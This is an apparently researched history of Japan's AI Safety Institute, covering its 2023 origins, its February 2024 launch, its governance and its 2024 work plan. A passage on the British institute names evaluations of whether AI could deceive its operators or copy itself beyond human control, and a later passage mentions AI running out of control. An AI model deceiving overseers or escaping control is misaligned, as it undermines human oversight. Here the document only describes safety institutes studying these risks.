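# The February 2024 Launch of Japan's AI Safety Institute

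## Why Japan decided in 2023 to create an AI safety institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body that works on methods for testing whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dangerous. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-affiliated body, with Akiko Murakami as its first director. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had announced the plan on 21 December 2023, seven weeks after Britain and the United States announced similar institutes.

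The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* defines an AI safety institute as a state-backed organisation that aims to evaluate advanced AI models and make sure they are safe. Safety evaluation means testing or reviewing an AI system to find out whether it can cause harm, and how badly. Testers might measure how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to build a chemical weapon. They might also act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave, which is called red teaming.

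In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued that the state should do this work. Most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons or national security that only governments hold. DSIT acknowledged that an evaluation may fail to find everything a model can do. The British institute would not declare any system "safe", take responsibility for a company's decision to release one, or act as a regulator.

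### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan began its own international work on AI in 2023 by seeking common rules. It held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and at the Hiroshima summit in May Kishida proposed talks on rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. These talks became the Hiroshima AI Process. In *安全、安心で信頼できるＡＩに向けて*, a speech at the OECD a year later, Kishida (2024) explained that the motive was an urgent worldwide need for international governance that would reduce risks such as disinformation and still let people get the most out of the technology. Also in May 2023, the government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts on AI policy led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo.

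By the end of October the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In their statement of 30 October, the G7 leaders singled out generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products (G7, 2023). The code has eleven points and is voluntary, as Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* notes. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers agreed on a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" for the process and a plan for further work.

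By early December, Japan had led negotiations with the six other G7 countries and the European Union, which also takes part in the G7, to an agreed text.

The process had not created a body to test AI models. The code leaves it to developers to act, and a government that wants to check whether they have acted needs people who can examine an AI system and an agreed method for doing so.

### The British and American institutes

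Britain took up testing at its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Kishida joined online on the second day, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023) from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. That day, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute.

The core of the UK institute already existed in the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary team that reported directly to Sunak. The institute would continue the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). DSIT gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and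 the public.

The institute's first evaluations were to cover four areas. They would test whether an AI system could help malicious users, for instance in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry, and whether it could damage society through bias, manipulation or loss of privacy. They would also test whether its safeguards held up under attack, and whether it had abilities that could put it beyond human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

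The American institute dates from the same few days. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI at the end of October, and his government placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In slides from March 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office described how the two institutes divided the work with industry. In the American design, NIST would write guidelines and tools, and developers would use them to test their own models before putting them on the market. Developers would then have to report the results and their countermeasures to the government. The British institute would both write guidelines and tools and test companies' models itself.

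The American institute took longer to get going. Kishida cited it as a precedent in December 2023, but the US government did not name the institute's leadership until 7 February 2024. The next day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to work with it. The Japanese Cabinet Office's paper on J-AISI's plans, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), describes the consortium's five working groups, whose subjects ranged from AI-generated content and red teaming to tests of whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

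### The decision of December 2023

On 14 December the ruling Liberal Democratic Party argued for a Japanese institute in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an "urgent recommendation" on AI safety and use. It was issued by the party's Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, whose AI project team had written a white paper on national strategy in April. The party praised the government's speed on the Hiroshima AI Process but thought more was needed, writing that "the world is looking at what comes after rule-making" (in translation). As evidence it listed the British summit, the British and American institutes, Biden's order, and guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries.

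The party wanted an institute that would cut across ministries and bring in experts on national security and cybersecurity as well as AI. It wanted the institute to work closely with its British and American counterparts, draw up standards, research safety and train people in AI governance. In the same recommendation, the party asked the government to prepare legislation to make companies comply with its planned guidelines for business. It also asked for full-time staff in the government's AI teams, where officials were doing the work alongside other jobs.

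The government was probably already working on the idea. Best of AI's *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk by new Japan body* (2023) summarises a Nikkei Asia report published the next day. According to that report, the government was planning a body, staffed by experienced people from the private sector, to study AI security, including the risk of civilian AI being put to military use. The body would focus on advanced products before their public release, and an announcement was likely at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council that month. Such a detailed plan is unlikely to have been drawn up in a day. The party may have proposed something the government already intended to do, or the two may have coordinated; the documents do not show which. On 16 December the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported that the new organisation would cooperate with its British and American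 counterparts.

The Council met at the Prime Minister's Office for 25 minutes on the morning of 21 December. The agenda covered the Hiroshima AI Process, the draft AI Guidelines for Business (Japan's voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI) and the Council's tasks for the coming year. The institute was not on the agenda or the list of papers. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), contain no expert comments on the plan. Ken Saito, the economy minister, whose ministry would help announce the launch two months later, did not mention it in his written statement.

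Kishida raised the institute in his closing remarks, which the minutes give in full. He argued in three sentences that international awareness of AI safety was growing, that Britain and the United States had created bodies for AI safety research, and that Japan therefore needed its own, to work with them, study methods of safety evaluation and draw up standards. He said the government would set it up "around January next year", but not which ministry would run it, how many people it would employ or what it would cost. The English-language notice, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council* (2023), does not mention the institute.

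Press accounts described a broader role for the institute than Kishida had. Digital Watch, a digital policy site, reported that the institute would help develop software to assess AI risks, coordinate with the United States and Britain, and accredit AI companies. Accreditation would have been by far the most significant of these functions, because the institute would decide which companies met a standard. Even if the scheme were voluntary, customers and public buyers might avoid a company that failed. This would have been much closer to regulation than anything DSIT had planned for the British institute.

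Kishida's remarks and the party's recommendation both mention standards, but neither mentions accreditation. An accreditor needs standards first, so officials may well have had accreditation in mind as a later step. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024), a slide deck that introduces the institute, lists its planned work as of November 2024. (J-AISI publishes under the name AISI Japan.) The list includes helping to study how certification and accreditation should operate, a much smaller role than accrediting anyone.

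### Two accounts of where the idea came from

The institute's own presentations trace its origin to the Hiroshima AI Process, and they have emphasized this more over time. An early English slide deck, AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), simply lists the events in order: the G7 principles and code in October 2023, the British summit in November, and Kishida's announcement in December. A year later, AISI Japan (2025) said that J-AISI was created "following the Hiroshima AI Process and the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit". Murakami used nearly the same words in a May 2025 talk, *AIのリスクと安全性*.

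AISI Japan's later accounts gave the summit less prominence. In August 2025, the headline of its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025) still named both the summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, but the timeline below it no longer included the summit and had added later offshoots of the Hiroshima AI Process. By July 2026, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) credited only the Hiroshima AI Process in its headline and mentioned the summit only in a source note.

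Documents from the months of the decision link the institute to its British and American counterparts rather than to the Hiroshima AI Process. Kishida spoke at length about the Hiroshima process on 21 December, but the domestic result he described was the AI Guidelines for Business, which the government would draw up "in light of" the G7 agreement. He then turned to safety as a further matter and cited British and American precedents. The party's recommendation likewise bases the guidelines on the Hiroshima texts and ties the institute to its counterparts in London and Washington.

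Officials maintained this position after the launch. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), attributes the founding to growing international interest in AI safety. Japan's Cabinet Office added that Japan was acting "like the United States and Britain". Its March slides listed the G7 framework and the institute as separate achievements, with the framework under the communications and foreign ministries and the institute under the Cabinet Office and other bodies.

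The Hiroshima account still has some support. The G7 had called on developers to let a third party assess their systems before launch, according to Best of AI's summary of the Nikkei report, which presents the Japanese plan as a follow-up to that call. Third-party assessment is hard to arrange in a country where nobody has developed a method for it. Kishida (2024) made a related point in *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）*, his video message to the next AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. He argued that the summits and the Hiroshima AI Process complemented each other because companies would not carry out the code of conduct without deeper international work on safety. But he presented the business guidelines as building on the Hiroshima results and introduced the institute separately, under safety evaluation.

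On balance, the documents support the British and American example as the immediate cause. The party's recommendation came six weeks after Sunak's announcement, and Kishida's statement came a week later. Both named the foreign institutes as partners for the new one. The Hiroshima AI Process explains why Japan was already heavily involved in AI governance and why a code of conduct might have seemed incomplete without testers, but not why Japan chose to address this with an AI safety institute. The later slides put the events in the right order, but they give the G7 talks a role that nobody gave them when the decision was made.

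Britain has also remained the benchmark for the institute's growth. Sanae Takaichi, who opened the Council's meeting of 21 December 2023 as minister for science and technology policy, later became prime minister and ordered that J-AISI be drastically strengthened. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* gives her target as a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain".

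## The announcement of 14 February 2024 and how it was reported

J-AISI opened about two weeks after the January date that Kishida had given in December. METI, the Cabinet Office and IPA announced it in a short joint release on 14 February 2024. The institute's website went up at the same time, according to its first annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025).

### The English release

The only reason METI gave in the English version was "the growing international interests about the AI safety". The institute would be set up within IPA and work with other ministries and agencies. METI would contribute the knowledge and contacts it had gained through IPA and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body.

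METI listed three main responsibilities and marked them "provisional". The institute would research and examine criteria and standards for safety evaluation, examine how to carry out such evaluations, and collaborate with similar institutes abroad. A criterion for a chatbot might be that it must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the method for testing this would have to specify how many ways testers should ask, in which languages, and who judges the answers.

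METI repeatedly used the verb "examine" to describe J-AISI's work. The institute was to work out how AI systems should be tested, but METI did not commit it to testing any.

METI named only the American and British institutes as foreign partners. AISI Japan later reported that the Japanese and American sides had already been working since January to match the terms of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with those of the NIST framework, a voluntary American method for managing AI risk.

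METI's announcement did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, which AISI Japan later put first in its account of its founding. It also gave no budget or staff numbers and mentioned no power over companies. Developers could not tell from the text whether J-AISI might ask to see a model before release, or what would happen if they refused. Five months later Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's secretary-general, gave a talk on AI regulation and noted on the title slide that J-AISI was not a regulatory department. He wrote that he was offering general information as an "information hub".

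The three duties METI listed do not include the accreditation role that Digital Watch had reported in December or the focus on unreleased products that Nikkei Asia had reported. Nikkei's other theme was military use. The list of participating ministries may reflect this, since it includes the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency, but METI did not explain what either would do.

### The Japanese version

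DataGuidance's *Japan*, a short notice on a regulatory information service, says the release is available only in Japanese, so METI probably posted the English translation later. A Japanese summary that AISI Japan and the Cabinet Office wrote the same month gives the same reason, host and three provisional duties as the English release, and adds several details.

The summary divides the first duty into three parts. J-AISI would survey safety standards and checking tools, anti-disinformation technology, and the relation between AI and cybersecurity; examine criteria and guidance; and consider what test environment this work needed. The test environment is the most practical item in either language, because it suggests that someone would eventually run an AI system there.

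The Japanese term for the survey work is *chōsa*, an investigation or study of what exists. METI's English version uses "research", which can also mean laboratory work. DataGuidance used "investigations", which is closer. Murakami (2024) said plainly in *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, slides from a talk that October, that J-AISI "is not an organisation that does research and development itself" (in translation). Someone who read only the English release could reasonably have expected the institute to do basic research, as the British institute did.

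The lists of participants also differ. METI's English list has nine ministries and agencies, including the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet, as a single entry. The Japanese summary instead lists the two parts of the Secretariat that took part, its national security staff and its cybersecurity centre, which brings the total to ten, the number the institute has used since. The Japanese summary also includes RIKEN, a large public research institute, among the research bodies, but the English release does not. The omission could be a mistake in the English text, or RIKEN could have been added to the membership late; the documents do not show which.

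### Akiko Murakami

METI's English text gives no details about the director beyond her name. Murakami joined IBM Japan's Tokyo research laboratory in April 1999 and moved to its software development laboratory in January 2016, according to a career summary from AISI Japan. Her field was language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language and led to chatbots. Her slides from June 2025 list her as a board member of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. In April 2021 she left for Sompo Japan, a large non-life insurer, to work on its digital transformation, and a year later she became its chief digital officer. She was also a visiting lecturer at Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute when she took over J-AISI.

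She kept her job at the insurer. Sompo Japan changed her title to chief data officer in April 2024, two months into the directorship, and in April 2025 she took the same role for the whole Sompo group. J-AISI's director had spent two decades at a technology company and also worked for a company that uses AI. An insurer is a customer for large AI models, so her potential conflict of interest is milder than that of an executive at a company that builds them. Her divided time was probably a bigger problem for a new organisation.

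Murakami set out her views in an online roundtable on 4 April 2024 with Matsuo, chair of the AI Strategy Council, and Chizuru Suga. Suga directed METI's Digital Economy Division, which the launch release names as the division in charge. Masakazu Toyoda, chairman of the Japan Economic Foundation, moderated the discussion, and the foundation published it in its magazine *Japan SPOTLIGHT*.

Toyoda asked Murakami about the disadvantages of AI. She replied that one could list bad points endlessly for any technology, such as fake news images, a company becoming liable because its AI makes things up, and the question of who is responsible for a fatal accident with a self-driving car. But she said AI can offset some of the labour shortage as Japan's workforce shrinks, and that avoiding AI out of fear is also a risk because a company may fall behind competitors that use it. She thought people overestimate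 dangers they do not understand, and suggested identifying where the risks actually appear and explaining them in terms that people outside cutting-edge engineering can follow.

The same fear led her to favour guidelines. She argued that complete freedom can make companies more nervous because nobody has told them where the danger begins, and that guidelines mark that point, like guardrails on a road. As director, she ruled out "major regulations that would stop innovation". She added, as a personal opinion, that rigid laws suit AI badly because the technology changes between a law's passage and its enforcement. She preferred guidelines that set out the government's current thinking, which the government would update as companies and academics reported back.

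This is a good argument about companies that want to behave well but do not know how. It is weaker for companies that know the guideline and would rather ignore it. Murakami did not discuss that case, and nobody at the table raised it.

She described the institute's job largely as collecting and passing on information. Companies that sell abroad must follow each country's changing rules, and she thought it wasteful for every company to track them alone. J-AISI would work with ministries to unify the guidelines, take suggestions from companies, and report back on developments abroad. Her time at IBM shaped this view. She had noticed that American companies readily exchange information with rivals on matters where they do not compete, and even lobby the government together, while Japanese companies tend to keep such information to themselves.

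Suga had high hopes for the institute on the same grounds. In the English translation of the roundtable, she calls it a possible "center for the smartest possible designs", which is hard to follow. In the Japanese text, she hopes that people will use the label of AI safety to identify problems that companies are better off solving together, and pool their ideas on them. She said Matsuo would support the institute as well.

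No one discussed safety evaluation, the subject of two of the three duties in the release. Matsuo came closest when he named some technical problems that needed research, such as how to keep a model from producing dangerous or discriminatory output. No one mentioned the weapons and cyberattacks that the British institute planned to test for. Murakami mentioned in passing a future risk from the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. These omissions were partly because Toyoda asked mainly about regulation and the competitiveness of Japanese companies.

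Her examples had become more serious by October. The slides for that talk include a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot about global warming, and a man in Japan whom police suspected of using AI to build ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. She also used an international standard's definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which means that someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate even when a test can measure it.

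### What ministers said in public

No transcript has been found of a press conference about the launch by Takaichi, Saito, Murakami or IPA, and there may have been no such press conference. Saito did meet reporters for six minutes on 2 February. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024), his opening remarks covered only the launch of GENIAC, a project to help developers of generative AI obtain computing power, with seven companies chosen for support.

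The minutes of the ministries' meeting on 29 February are the earliest known official record of Takaichi or Murakami speaking about the institute. A month later, Takaichi mentioned it in one sentence of a speech to a conference of the Boston Global Forum's Japanese branch, describing it as "an organization to study AI safety evaluation methods" (Takaichi, 2024, *Sanae Takaichi’s speech at the 3rd Shinzo Abe Initiative Conference*). She had just warned that generative AI could spread disinformation, and she then said that the guidelines for business would appear in April.

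### The press coverage

MLex, a subscription news service that covers regulation, published the first report, *Japan launches its own AI safety institute* (2024), at 04:11 GMT on 14 February, early afternoon in Tokyo. Its summary led with safety concerns and with evaluation standards that Japan would develop "in lock step" with the American and British institutes. This wording was stronger than the official text, in which METI promised to "deepen cooperation" while it examined standards. MLex also singled out the Cabinet Secretariat, the police and the Ministry of Defense from the long list of participants, which made the institute look more like a security body than the full list does.

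Security NEXT, a Japanese news site on information security, followed on 15 February with a plainer headline, closer to the release, that IPA had set up a body to study methods of evaluating AI safety. DataGuidance restated the three duties without adding to them, but it credited METI alone with founding the institute. MLex had credited the announcement to the Cabinet Office and METI. The confusion is understandable, because three bodies had issued the release and METI had not explained which of them would instruct J-AISI.

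On 27 February, Werner (2024) covered the launch in *Japan Launches AI Safety Institute*, an article for BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The article follows the English release closely, which suggests that METI had published the translation by then. Werner changed one verb, describing J-AISI as developing evaluation methods where METI described it as "examining" them. He also gave a motive for the launch, writing that people were increasingly worried about AI systems behaving in uncontrolled ways and that accidents with self-driving cars had shown the need for precautions. METI mentioned neither, and Werner gave no source. The article ends with an offer of the company's audit services.

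In March the EU-Japan Centre circulated a shortened copy of the release. The Centre is a joint venture of the European Commission and the Japanese government that promotes business between the EU and Japan.

None of these accounts expressed doubt about the institute. They did not cover its cost, its staff numbers, or whether the director could do the job alongside another one. They also did not explain how a body without legal powers would get access to the models that most needed testing, or what had become of the accreditation role reported in December. But these were short notices for professional readers, so they are poor evidence of what people in Japan thought of the plan.

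The national press might have examined the launch more closely. The Yomiuri Shimbun had covered the plan in December, but no report of the launch itself has been found from a national daily, the broadcaster NHK, or the news agencies Kyodo and Jiji. They may still have covered it, since news organisations often remove older stories or put them behind a paywall.

### Third in the world, first in Asia?

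The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has described J-AISI as the third institute of its kind in the world and the first in Asia. The claim is correct by date of founding, since only Britain and the United States founded theirs earlier. A report by Yoo, Noh and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute lists the same three countries as having set up institutes, and dates South Korea's own official plan to May 2024.

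Murakami's October slides listed South Korea and Canada as preparing institutes, with South Korea hoping to become the hub for Asia. She dated the European Union's AI Office, which promotes AI and enforces the EU's AI law as well as working on safety, to May 2024. Australia had a national research institute doing the work of a safety institute, and Singapore had given the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. J-AISI was the first in Asia that a government founded for the purpose, but Singapore is the hardest case for the broader claim of "first in Asia", because people at the centre may already have been doing some of the work before it received the title.

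The party's ranking is based only on dates. By its own count, J-AISI had about 30 people in January 2025, including part-time staff. It put the American institute and the EU office at about 60 each and the British institute at about 100.

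## The meeting of 29 February 2024, which set out the structure and work plan

Ministries and research bodies met for the first time as J-AISI's liaison council on 29 February 2024, for 35 minutes from 17:30. At the meeting, the government established who would instruct J-AISI, which METI's launch release had not explained 15 days earlier. The Cabinet Office runs the council, which sets government policy for the institute.

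Japan's Cabinet Office lists 22 people as present in its minutes. Most ministries sent a bureau chief or an official of similar rank, including the head of the National Police Agency's cyber bureau. The heads of RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and IPA also attended.

### Takaichi's and Murakami's requests

Takaichi opened the meeting by reviewing unfinished work. Public consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business had ended, and the Cabinet Office and other ministries were studying how to make sure companies followed them. A group of ruling-party legislators had published the outline of a bill on "responsible AI". So J-AISI began work before the government had decided whether to back its voluntary guidelines with law.

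She then said that the institute's work covered many fields and that it could not produce good results without the organizations at the meeting. She asked them to join policy discussions, share what they knew and help with staff. She did not say how many people J-AISI needed or for how long.

The plan allowed ministries to contribute through committee seats, secondments and concurrent posts, in which an official keeps their existing job. This was a quick way to staff a two-week-old organisation. It also risked adding to the part-time AI work in government that the ruling party had criticised in December.

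Murakami, who was keeping her job at an insurer, said she had worked with AI as a researcher, a developer of AI software and a user. She said safety had mattered to her in each role, and that the rapid progress of generative AI now meant she dealt with its risks daily at work. Her jobs had also given her contacts in universities, among developers and in business, whose opinions she could bring to the institute.

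Murakami said that the international movement on AI safety had begun with the Hiroshima AI Process and that Japan had led it. She was not describing the origin of J-AISI, which Takaichi had just introduced without mentioning the G7 talks. Murakami said Japan should work with the British and American institutes and learn from countries that were ahead, until it could lead. J-AISI would write the results into guidelines.

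Murakami also wanted J-AISI to help the Japanese AI industry compete abroad, and to help people in Japan use the world's most advanced technology without worry. She did not discuss how these aims could conflict. An institute that writes guidance can pursue both fairly easily, but one that tested named companies' models and published the results would find it harder, because publishing a bad result for a Japanese company would help users and hurt the industry.

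The ministries and research bodies spoke for the rest of the meeting. The Cabinet Office summarized their remarks in one sentence, reporting only that they had spoken about their cooperation with the institute and their contributions to it. It is unclear from this summary whether any ministry promised staff to Takaichi.

### From the liaison council to the five teams

The liaison council is the top level of the structure. Under the founding rules from the Cabinet Office, its members consider government policy on AI safety together. They hold their seats by post, so a new bureau chief automatically replaces the old one. Murakami is also a member. The council tells the institute what government policy is, and the institute reports its plans and results to the council.

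Officials expected the council to meet two or three times a year. That is often enough to set a direction but not to supervise daily work. The council met again on 18 June 2024 and for a third time on 26 March 2025. Officials from the health, agriculture and transport ministries also attended the third meeting, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

Murakami chairs the steering committee inside J-AISI that makes decisions about operations. Its members are section chiefs from the ministries and representatives of the partner research bodies. J-AISI's April 2024 draft rules for the committee provided for a meeting about once a month, and its March 2025 revision kept that frequency.

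The April rules added a managers' meeting about once a week, which the February plan had not mentioned. Besides the institute's own staff, only the Cabinet Office, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications have seats at it. METI and the communications ministry had written the AI Guidelines for Business together. The other seven ministries and agencies, including the police and the Ministry of Defense, would normally follow the work through the monthly committee. J-AISI was to ask the Cabinet Office for help whenever it needed to settle something between ministries.

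Five teams in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center do the work. In the February plan, AISI Japan and the Cabinet Office divided it as follows:

- The planning team coordinates the institute, runs its website and handles international relations.
- The technology team carries out surveys and studies red teaming.
- The framework team works on safety criteria and on how to evaluate AI using the business guidelines.
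- The standards team follows the development of technical standards and responds to it.
- The security team studies technology against disinformation.

The steering committee may also set up subcommittees on particular themes, with companies and academics as members. Research bodies may register their own related projects with J-AISI, which then publicises them as part of its programme. For instance, by October 2024 the National Institute of Informatics had registered a project to build a dataset for testing the safety of language models. The researchers stay with their own employers, so J-AISI can present a much wider programme than its staff could carry out, but it does not control most of the work.

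The red-teaming procedure is an example of how a task moves through these levels. The February plan assigned it to the technology team as part of the team's duty to examine a test environment, with a draft due around August. On 4 June the steering committee received a progress report, AISI Japan's *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024). By then, research on evaluation methods and red teaming had started, and staff were still discussing the test environment internally.

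Two weeks later the liaison council received nearly the same slides, with the August date unchanged, under the title *AISIの取組状況と今後の取組予定* (2024). The minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office record that ministries voiced their expectations of the institute and their willingness to cooperate, but contain no instruction on red teaming or any other task. The minutes are brief and may omit some of the discussion, but they suggest that the council mostly heard what the institute was doing and approved of it.

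J-AISI published the result on 25 September as a guide for companies that develop or provide AI systems. According to AISI Japan's October paper for the steering committee, *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024), the guide covers who should carry out a red-teaming exercise and when, how to plan and run it, and how to draw up improvements afterwards. The February plan gave the technology team the job of writing instructions for others and included no step at which J-AISI would attack a model itself.

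### The timetable for 2024

The February plan set approximate dates for seven tasks over the next six months.

| Planned date | Task | Main team |
|---|---|---|
| March | Exchange views with the British and American directors and with Japanese bodies | Planning |
| End of March | Publish a Japanese translation of the NIST framework | Framework, standards |
| April | Set a policy for research projects | Technology, security |
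| By May | Set a policy for international cooperation | Planning |
| End of May | Publish a crosswalk between the AI Guidelines for Business and the NIST framework | Framework, standards |
| July | Settle the perspectives for safety evaluation | Planning, framework |
| August | Draft a red-teaming procedure | Technology |

A crosswalk matches the items of one framework to those of another. A company that already managed its AI risks with the American NIST framework could use this one to find the corresponding Japanese guidance, and a Japanese company could do the reverse. Other countries and standards bodies had also matched texts to the NIST framework, including Singapore's testing framework and an international standard for managing AI. In slides from June 2024, Hiramoto pointed out that Japan could therefore use the NIST framework as a reference point for comparing its guidelines with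 those of other countries.

By then the institute had split the crosswalk into two parts. One compared the terms in the Japanese and American texts, and the other, due in August, would compare the texts item by item.

The timetable had J-AISI first agree on vocabulary with the Americans, then set out the evaluation perspectives, and then explain the red-teaming procedure. The evaluation perspectives are the aspects of an AI system that an evaluator should examine, such as whether it treats people fairly or keeps personal data private. They had to come before the red-teaming procedure because a tester who attacks a system needs to know what counts as a failure.

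Every item in the timetable was a document, a policy or a conversation. This plan was realistic for an organisation that still had to find its staff. A company with no experience of AI testing could also use a guide sooner than it could use a government laboratory. But the timetable gave no date for a working test environment, which J-AISI would need before it could test anything.

### Consulting ministries before dealing with foreign institutes

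In a footnote to the plan, the government set a condition on J-AISI's international work. Before dealing with a foreign counterpart, J-AISI must consult the relevant ministries about the position it intends to take, or at least inform them of it, and it must promptly report the results to them afterwards. The stated purpose is to keep its work consistent with the rest of the government's.

If the American institute proposed a joint test of a model, for example, the planning team would tell the ministries how it intended to reply before replying. The wording does not require the ministries' permission, but the difference may be small in practice, because a new institute that depends on ministries for staff would be unwise to ignore an objection from one.

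The government had reasons to want this rule. The foreign and communications ministries had negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process, and a promise by J-AISI to a foreign partner could have conflicted with what they had agreed. Foreign officials might also assume that J-AISI spoke for Japan, although it sits in an agency outside the ministries. The rule does, however, slow J-AISI's dealings with foreign partners. The plan has no similar footnote for domestic work, so J-AISI could ask a Japanese company for its opinion more freely than it could ask the British institute.

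The rule affected much of J-AISI's work in its first months. Murakami or her colleagues joined a panel with the British and American directors at Stanford University on 16 April, attended the Seoul summit in May, and held talks with officials from the European Union, Singapore, Australia and South Korea. Hiramoto said in July that international cooperation was the institute's most active area.

### The Japanese mandate beside the British and American ones

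On 26 March 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office compared the three countries' arrangements in a paper on AI policy. The table below follows that comparison.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Developers, with guidelines and tools from NIST | The institute, which also writes guidelines and tools for developers | No tester named; the institute studies criteria and methods |
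| Must developers report? | Yes, their test results and countermeasures | No duty listed | No duty listed |
| Which AI | AI that poses serious risks to national security, the economy, or health and safety | AI with both civilian and military uses, or that could serve in cyberattacks | Not limited to generative AI or large general-purpose models (pending) |

Japan's institute had a wider scope than the American and British institutes but weaker means of acting on it. The other two concentrated on AI that could do severe damage, while Japan's would also cover systems such as a program that screens job applicants or steers a factory robot. Officials had marked the entry for Japan's scope with a "P", their usual sign for a pending item, so the scope was a working assumption.

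A wide scope suits an institute that writes general guidance, since most companies use AI for ordinary purposes and few build the most powerful models. It is harder to defend for an institute that tests AI systems, because each kind of system needs different experts and equipment. A staff of a few dozen would be too small to examine medical software, robots and large language models all in depth.

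The Japanese plan also gave J-AISI no source of information about particular models, neither reports from developers nor tests of its own.

J-AISI took a more favourable view of its position, arguing in a comparison it presented to the liaison council on 18 June that Japan was not behind and was ahead in some respects. It cited guidelines on the quality of machine learning, and related tools, from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It acknowledged that Britain stressed evaluation and testing, had released an open-source tool for this and had begun to test AI systems. Britain and the United States had also agreed to try joint testing.

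The evidence is better for standards than for testing. Japan was leading 17 of the 55 projects in the international committee that writes technical standards for AI, which made it one of the committee's largest contributors. Guidelines on quality management took expertise to write and help companies build reliable products, but they do not show whether a particular new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, which the British institute had set out to learn.

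### Hiramoto's account in July 2024

Hiramoto gave the fullest explanation of this design in a talk on 22 July 2024, at a seminar held by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation for the digital economy. He was secretary-general and a deputy director of J-AISI, and since July 2023 he had headed the IPA centre that houses the institute's five teams. Before that, he worked on data strategy at the government's Digital Agency.

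Hiramoto described J-AISI as a behind-the-scenes organisation that gives technical support to the Cabinet Office and other parts of government as they consider regulation. Its secretariat had been fully running only since April and had 25 or 26 people. He put the European Union's AI Office at about 60 and other countries' institutes at 30 to 40, and concluded that all of them were still growing. However, his June slides had listed a staff of 100 at the British institute, so Japan was further behind Britain in staffing than his July figures suggested.

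The institute was placed in IPA partly because the agency already had a security centre. In answer to a question, Hiramoto explained that the centre's staff had covered AI in their surveys and that some of them now also worked for J-AISI. He saw little difference between the risks of AI and those of other computer systems. He said many existing security measures would apply to AI, with additions for problems specific to it, such as whether a generated picture of a face could fool a face-recognition system.

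This is a good reason if the main dangers of AI resemble those of ordinary software, but it applies less well to dangers that come from a model's own abilities. A participant asked whether J-AISI was considering such risks, which Hiramoto understood to mean general-purpose AI running out of control. He said that journalists often asked about this too, and that the institute knew of the risk from published research but had taken no concrete action because it had to deal with the basics first. He accepted that Japan would need to respond in the future. The British institute had included the same risk among the subjects of its first evaluations.

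Another participant asked who would deal with a company that ignored its industry's guidelines. Hiramoto answered that J-AISI did not expect to instruct anyone. The ministry in charge of each industry would issue any warnings under its existing laws. If the institute found a new risk while collecting cases, it would add the risk to a checklist.

He thought Japan, Europe and the United States relied on law to somewhat different degrees but hardly differed in substance, so the gaps between their rules posed almost no risk. This is more plausible for the principles than for their enforcement. All three might want a company to test its model for dangerous abilities, but a company that skipped the test would face different consequences in each place.

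Hiramoto also left the scope of the work open, as the Cabinet Office had in March. J-AISI would set it flexibly as it learned what other countries were doing and what companies needed. He said opinions were divided on accreditation. Officials were only beginning to discuss whether a scheme should certify products or organisations, and whether companies could certify themselves.

The larger question of whether Japan needed binding rules on AI had just gone to a new study group under the AI Strategy Council. Matsuo was to chair the group, and a draft from the Council named Murakami as his deputy.

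## What the institute delivered against its launch plan

J-AISI published all the guides and comparisons in its 2024 timetable by the end of September that year, most of them late. The earliest tests of advanced models that it is known to have run by itself did not appear until October 2026, more than two and a half years after the launch.

### Standards and criteria

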